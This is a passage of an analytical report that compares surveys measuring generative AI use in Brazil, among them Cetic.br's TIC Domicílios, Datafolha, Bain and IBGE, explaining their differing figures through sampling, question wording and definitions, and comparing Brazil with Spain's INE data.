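| TIC Domicílios | March to September 2025, at home | 24,535 residents aged 10 or over | Use of generative AI in the previous three months | 32% of internet users, or 27% of residents |
| Datafolha, first edition | 7 to 15 July 2025, face to face in busy public places | 2,798 people aged 16 or over | How often they use text generators | 43% use them |
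| Bain | July 2025 | 1,697 respondents | Whether they use or have ever used generative AI in daily life | 58% |
| Cetic.br, information | August and September 2025, online | 5,250 internet users aged 16 or over | Which generative AI tools they had used | 47% had used ChatGPT |
| Cetic.br, privacy | December 2025, online | 2,500 internet users aged 16 or over | How often AI users use it | 29% of AI users daily or almost daily |
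| Datafolha, second edition | 13 to 30 October 2026, face to face | 3,180 people aged 12 or over | Use of text generators | 58% of those aged 16 or over |

### Datafolha's higher figure for 2025

Datafolha's 43% is a share of everyone aged 16 or over, online or not, so the comparable Cetic.br figure is 27%, not 32%. Timing can't explain the 16-point gap, because Datafolha conducted its interviews while Cetic.br's were still under way. Age limits can't explain it either. Cetic.br includes children aged 10 to 15, but 38% of them had used AI, so leaving them out would lower its figure and widen the gap.

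The three-month limit in TIC Domicílios explains a little of the difference from Datafolha's 43%. That figure includes the 7% of respondents who use text generators less than once a month, some of whom would not have used one in the previous three months. Excluding all of them would still leave 36%.

Datafolha's interviewers approached people in places with a lot of foot traffic, so they probably interviewed too few people who seldom go out. Datafolha weighted the answers by sex, age, region, type of municipality and class, but this can't correct for differences within a group. A 75-year-old in a shopping street is likely to be healthier, busier and more used to technology than one who stays at home. Unlike Cetic.br, Datafolha also did not weight by schooling, which is closely related to AI use.

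| Group | Cetic.br, share of residents | Datafolha, share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | 52% | 73% |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 42% | 59% |
| Aged 35 to 44 | 28% | 46% |
| Aged 45 to 59 | 15% | 32% |
| Aged 60 or over | 3% | 17% |
| Class C | 28% | 46% |
| Classes DE | 12% | 23% |

Datafolha's figure for people aged 60 or over is more than five times Cetic.br's, as one would expect if Datafolha's sample misses older people who stay at home. But the largest gap in percentage points is among people aged 16 to 24, who go out a lot, so the place of interview probably does not explain the whole difference.

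The wording of the questions probably affects the figures too. Datafolha named ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Copilot as examples, which helps people who don't know the term "generative AI". It also asked how often people used such tools, on a scale that included "less than once a month", which makes it easy to report very occasional use.

Other answers from the same interviews show how much wording can matter. While 43% said they used text generators, 56% said they had used AI to summarise documents, find information quickly or answer complex questions, and 58% to search for a topic. In all, 76% had used it for at least one of the purposes Datafolha listed. Some of these respondents may have been thinking of an ordinary web search.

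The 93% comes from a much wider definition of AI. Datafolha counts people as AI users if they use social networks such as Instagram and WhatsApp (89% in 2025), recommendation systems such as Netflix's and YouTube's (78%), or navigation apps (63%). This definition covers almost everyone with a phone. The total stayed at 93% in 2026 even though the share using text generators had risen by 15 points, so it does not track the spread of generative AI.

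#### Reasons and payment

Datafolha also asked two questions that TIC Domicílios lacks. One was about the main reason people had never used voice assistants or tools that generate text, images or video. Lack of interest came first, at 34%, followed by not knowing what the tools were (24%), difficulty in using them (17%) and distrust (15%). Only 3% chose lack of internet access, and another 3% chose lack of a computer or phone.

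In TIC Domicílios, which let people give several reasons for not using generative AI, 76% cited lack of interest or need, well ahead of any other reason. Datafolha asked for a single reason, and more people chose lack of knowledge or difficulty (41% together) than lack of interest. This supports Cetic.br's emphasis on exclusion, though Datafolha's question covered only 696 people and a wider set of tools.

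The other question was about payment. In 2025, 69% of people who used voice assistants or generators of text, images or video used only free versions. The share was 64% in classes A and B and 71% in D and E. People in classes D and E were also more likely than those in A and B to say they used only paid versions (14% against 9%), perhaps because some counted the cost of a phone or a data plan.

### Cetic.br's online surveys

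Even Cetic.br's own figures differ. In its online survey on information, 47% of internet users aged 16 or over had used ChatGPT, so at least that share had used a generative AI tool. The household survey, which ran during some of the same weeks, put the share who had used one at 32%.

The online survey also shows a much smaller class gap. In classes A and B, 52% had used ChatGPT, about the same as the share of class B users in TIC Domicílios who had used any AI. In classes D and E, 42% had used ChatGPT, compared with only 16% for all AI tools together in the household survey. The two surveys therefore differ almost entirely on people outside the richest classes, probably because poorer people who fill in online questionnaires are more at ease with technology than other poor internet users. Asking about each tool by name may also have raised the figures, particularly for the Meta AI assistant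 inside WhatsApp, which 38% of people who go online only by phone had used.

#### Frequency of use

According to Cetic.br, 29% of AI users in the privacy survey used AI daily or almost daily. The share was 39% in classes A and B, 27% in C, and 20% in D and E. The real gap between classes may be wider if online questionnaires attract the more practised users in poorer classes.

Other surveys found more frequent use. In Datafolha's first edition, 17% of people used text generators at least once a day, or about 40% of those who used them. In Bain's survey, the share was 57% of users. These differences are hard to explain. Cetic.br's figure should have been higher than Datafolha's, since its category also includes "almost every day" and its interviews took place five months later. Perhaps Cetic.br's online survey counted more people who use AI only occasionally.

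#### Feelings and emotional support

The privacy survey also covered what people share with AI tools. In its summary of the survey, NIC.br reports that 73% of AI users had shared subjects related to work or study, 58% their tastes and preferences, 54% feelings and emotions, 52% health data, and 50% photos of themselves or people they knew. Two thirds were worried or very worried about what the companies behind the tools do with their data.

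The headline of Bahia Notícias' *Mais da metade dos brasileiros usa IA para suporte emocional* presents the survey as showing that more than half of Brazil's AI users turn to the technology for emotional support. The 54% figure does not show this, because someone who mentions being nervous while asking for help with a job interview has shared a feeling but hasn't necessarily looked for comfort. NIC.br does write that people increasingly use generative AI for advice, emotional support and company, but the share who do so could be well below 54%.

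### Surveys by companies

Bain asked people whether they "have used or do use" ("Você já usou ou usa") generative AI in their daily lives. The question had no time limit, so someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 could answer yes, but that can't account for most of the difference from TIC Domicílios. Multiplying Bain's 58% by the 57% of those users who use AI daily gives 33% of all its respondents. That is about the same share that Cetic.br found had used AI even once in three months. Bain's respondents must have been unusually keen users of AI compared with Brazilian internet users as a whole.

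Jornal de Brasília's *Brasil se destaca no uso de inteligência artificial, aponta pesquisa* (2026) covers a survey that Ipsos carried out with Google. It put Brazil above the global average in generative AI use and found high trust in the technology's effects. Google sells Gemini, so it has a commercial interest in showing that AI is popular. International surveys like this one also often recruit people online. In Brazil, where 15% of people are not internet users and poorer users seem very different from those who answer online questionnaires, this can make AI use look far more common than it is.

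Bain also ranks Brazil above developed countries. Its chart combines a Google and Ipsos survey from 2024, its own American survey from December 2024 and its Brazilian one from July 2025. Because use is growing quickly, Brazil's lead over the United States may partly come from the seven months between Bain's two surveys.

### Cetic.br and IBGE on internet access

Any estimate of the number of AI users also depends on how many people are online, and two Brazilian sources give different figures. IBGE, the statistics office, puts the number of internet users in 2025 at 168.7 million, according to TeleSíntese's *Uso da internet supera 90% da população pela primeira vez* (2026). Correio Braziliense's *Novo recorde de conectados* (2026) gives IBGE's total for people aged 10 or over as 186.4 million, so 90.5% were online. Cetic.br's figures are 157 million and 85%. The two sets of figures are easy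 to confuse because IBGE's results slides, *TIC Domicílios* (2026), have the same title as Cetic.br's survey.

The definition of a user explains roughly half of the gap of 12 million between Cetic.br's and IBGE's figures. Cetic.br's extended concept adds people who use connected apps without reporting internet use, which raises its total to 163 million and narrows the gap to about 6 million. Age limits and population totals do not explain the difference, since both surveys cover people aged 10 or over and Cetic.br's figures imply a population of about 185 million, close to IBGE's.

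The rest may come from how the two surveys collect answers. IBGE generally lets one resident answer for others in the home, while Cetic.br questions the person it has selected. A daughter who sees her father watching videos on his phone will probably call him an internet user, even if he wouldn't describe himself that way. Nobody has shown how much this matters. The timing of the interviews probably matters little, since the share of people online now changes slowly.

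The gap is wider for homes. TeleSíntese's *Internet alcança 95% dos domicílios no Brasil* (2026) reports IBGE's figure of 95% of households connected, nine points above Cetic.br's 86%. IBGE's slides label this indicator as internet use in the home, while Cetic.br asks whether the household has access. Families that rely on mobile data may therefore count as connected only in IBGE's figure.

The disagreement makes a fairly small difference to the AI figures. If 32% of IBGE's 168.7 million internet users had used AI, there would be 54 million AI users instead of 50 million. But the extra 12 million people in IBGE's count are probably older and poorer than other users, like the people Cetic.br adds in its extended count. If they used AI at the same rate as users in classes D and E (16%), they would add about 2 million AI users. If none of them used it, the total would stay at 50 million, and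 the share of internet users who had used AI would fall to 30%.

### Spain and the growth in 2026

Cetic.br took its AI questions from Eurostat's, but Eurostat's percentages cover all residents aged 16 to 74, while the 32% covers internet users aged 10 or over. The closest Brazilian equivalent is the 27% of residents. Matching Eurostat's age range would change that figure only slightly, because leaving out children under 16 would lower it and leaving out people aged 75 or over, few of whom use AI, would raise it.

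The *Encuesta sobre Equipamiento y Uso de Tecnologías de la Información y Comunicación* (2026), from Spain's statistics office, INE, uses the European base. It found that 54.8% of residents aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI in the previous three months, 16.9 points more than in 2025. The 2025 share was therefore 37.9%, about 11 points above Brazil's on the same base. Comparing it with Brazil's 32% would make the gap look like 6 points.

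About a third of the 11-point gap between Spain and Brazil comes from Brazil's larger offline population. In 2025, 97.4% of Spanish households with someone aged 16 to 74 had broadband. If about the same share of people were online, about 39% of Spain's internet users had used AI, 7 points more than in Brazil.

The share of Spaniards who use AI grew by almost half in one year. Spain's 2026 figure is twice Brazil's 2025 figure, but much of that difference comes from the extra year of growth.

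Brazil has almost certainly seen rapid growth as well. The share of people using text generators in the Fundação Itaú surveys rose from 43% to 58%. C-Level Folha describes this as the change over one year, but the two rounds of interviews were 15 months apart. Over the same period, the share who had heard of AI rose from 82% to 91%. *Brasileiros perdem o medo de serem substituídos por IA* (Levorato, 2026) reports on a separate Datafolha poll, in which use of AI at work also grew and fewer people feared losing their jobs to machines. In the Fundação Itaú surveys, however, the share who saw AI as a threat to their occupation stayed at 49%.

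#### Benefits by class

The second Fundação Itaú survey also covered who benefits from AI, which TIC Domicílios did not. Among workers, 61% in classes A and B said AI had a positive effect on how they work, compared with 40% in C and 24% in D and E. The figure was 62% for workers with higher education and 21% for those with elementary schooling. These are workers' own impressions, and the figures for poorer workers are lower partly because fewer of them use generative AI. They still make Cetic.br's warning about unequal benefits more plausible.

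Gains in time were less common. Of AI users aged 16 or over, 22% said they had gained time, 8% said they had lost some, and 70% had noticed no change. This group includes people whose only contact with AI is through social media or a navigation app, so the result is weak evidence about chatbots.

Among AI users with elementary schooling, 51% said they never had to redo, correct or add to what it produced, compared with 9% of those with higher education. Some users with less schooling probably ask for simpler things, and others may not notice the mistakes. In the 2025 survey, 18% of people with elementary schooling who studied with AI never checked its answers, compared with 5% of those with higher education.

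#### A rough estimate for 2026

The growth in these two surveys suggests how out of date the 32% may be. If AI use among Brazil's internet users had grown in the same proportion as use of text generators in the Fundação Itaú surveys, it would now be about 43%. If it had risen by as many percentage points as in Spain, it would be 49%. Using Cetic.br's count of internet users, that would be between 68 and 77 million people instead of 50 million. These are only guesses, and they assume that Brazilians who are hard to reach in the street took up AI as quickly as those who are easy to reach.

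The differences between classes in TIC Domicílios are probably less out of date than its overall figure. In October 2026, 52% of people in classes A and B named ChatGPT when asked which AI tools they knew or used, compared with 33% in class C and 14% in D and E.
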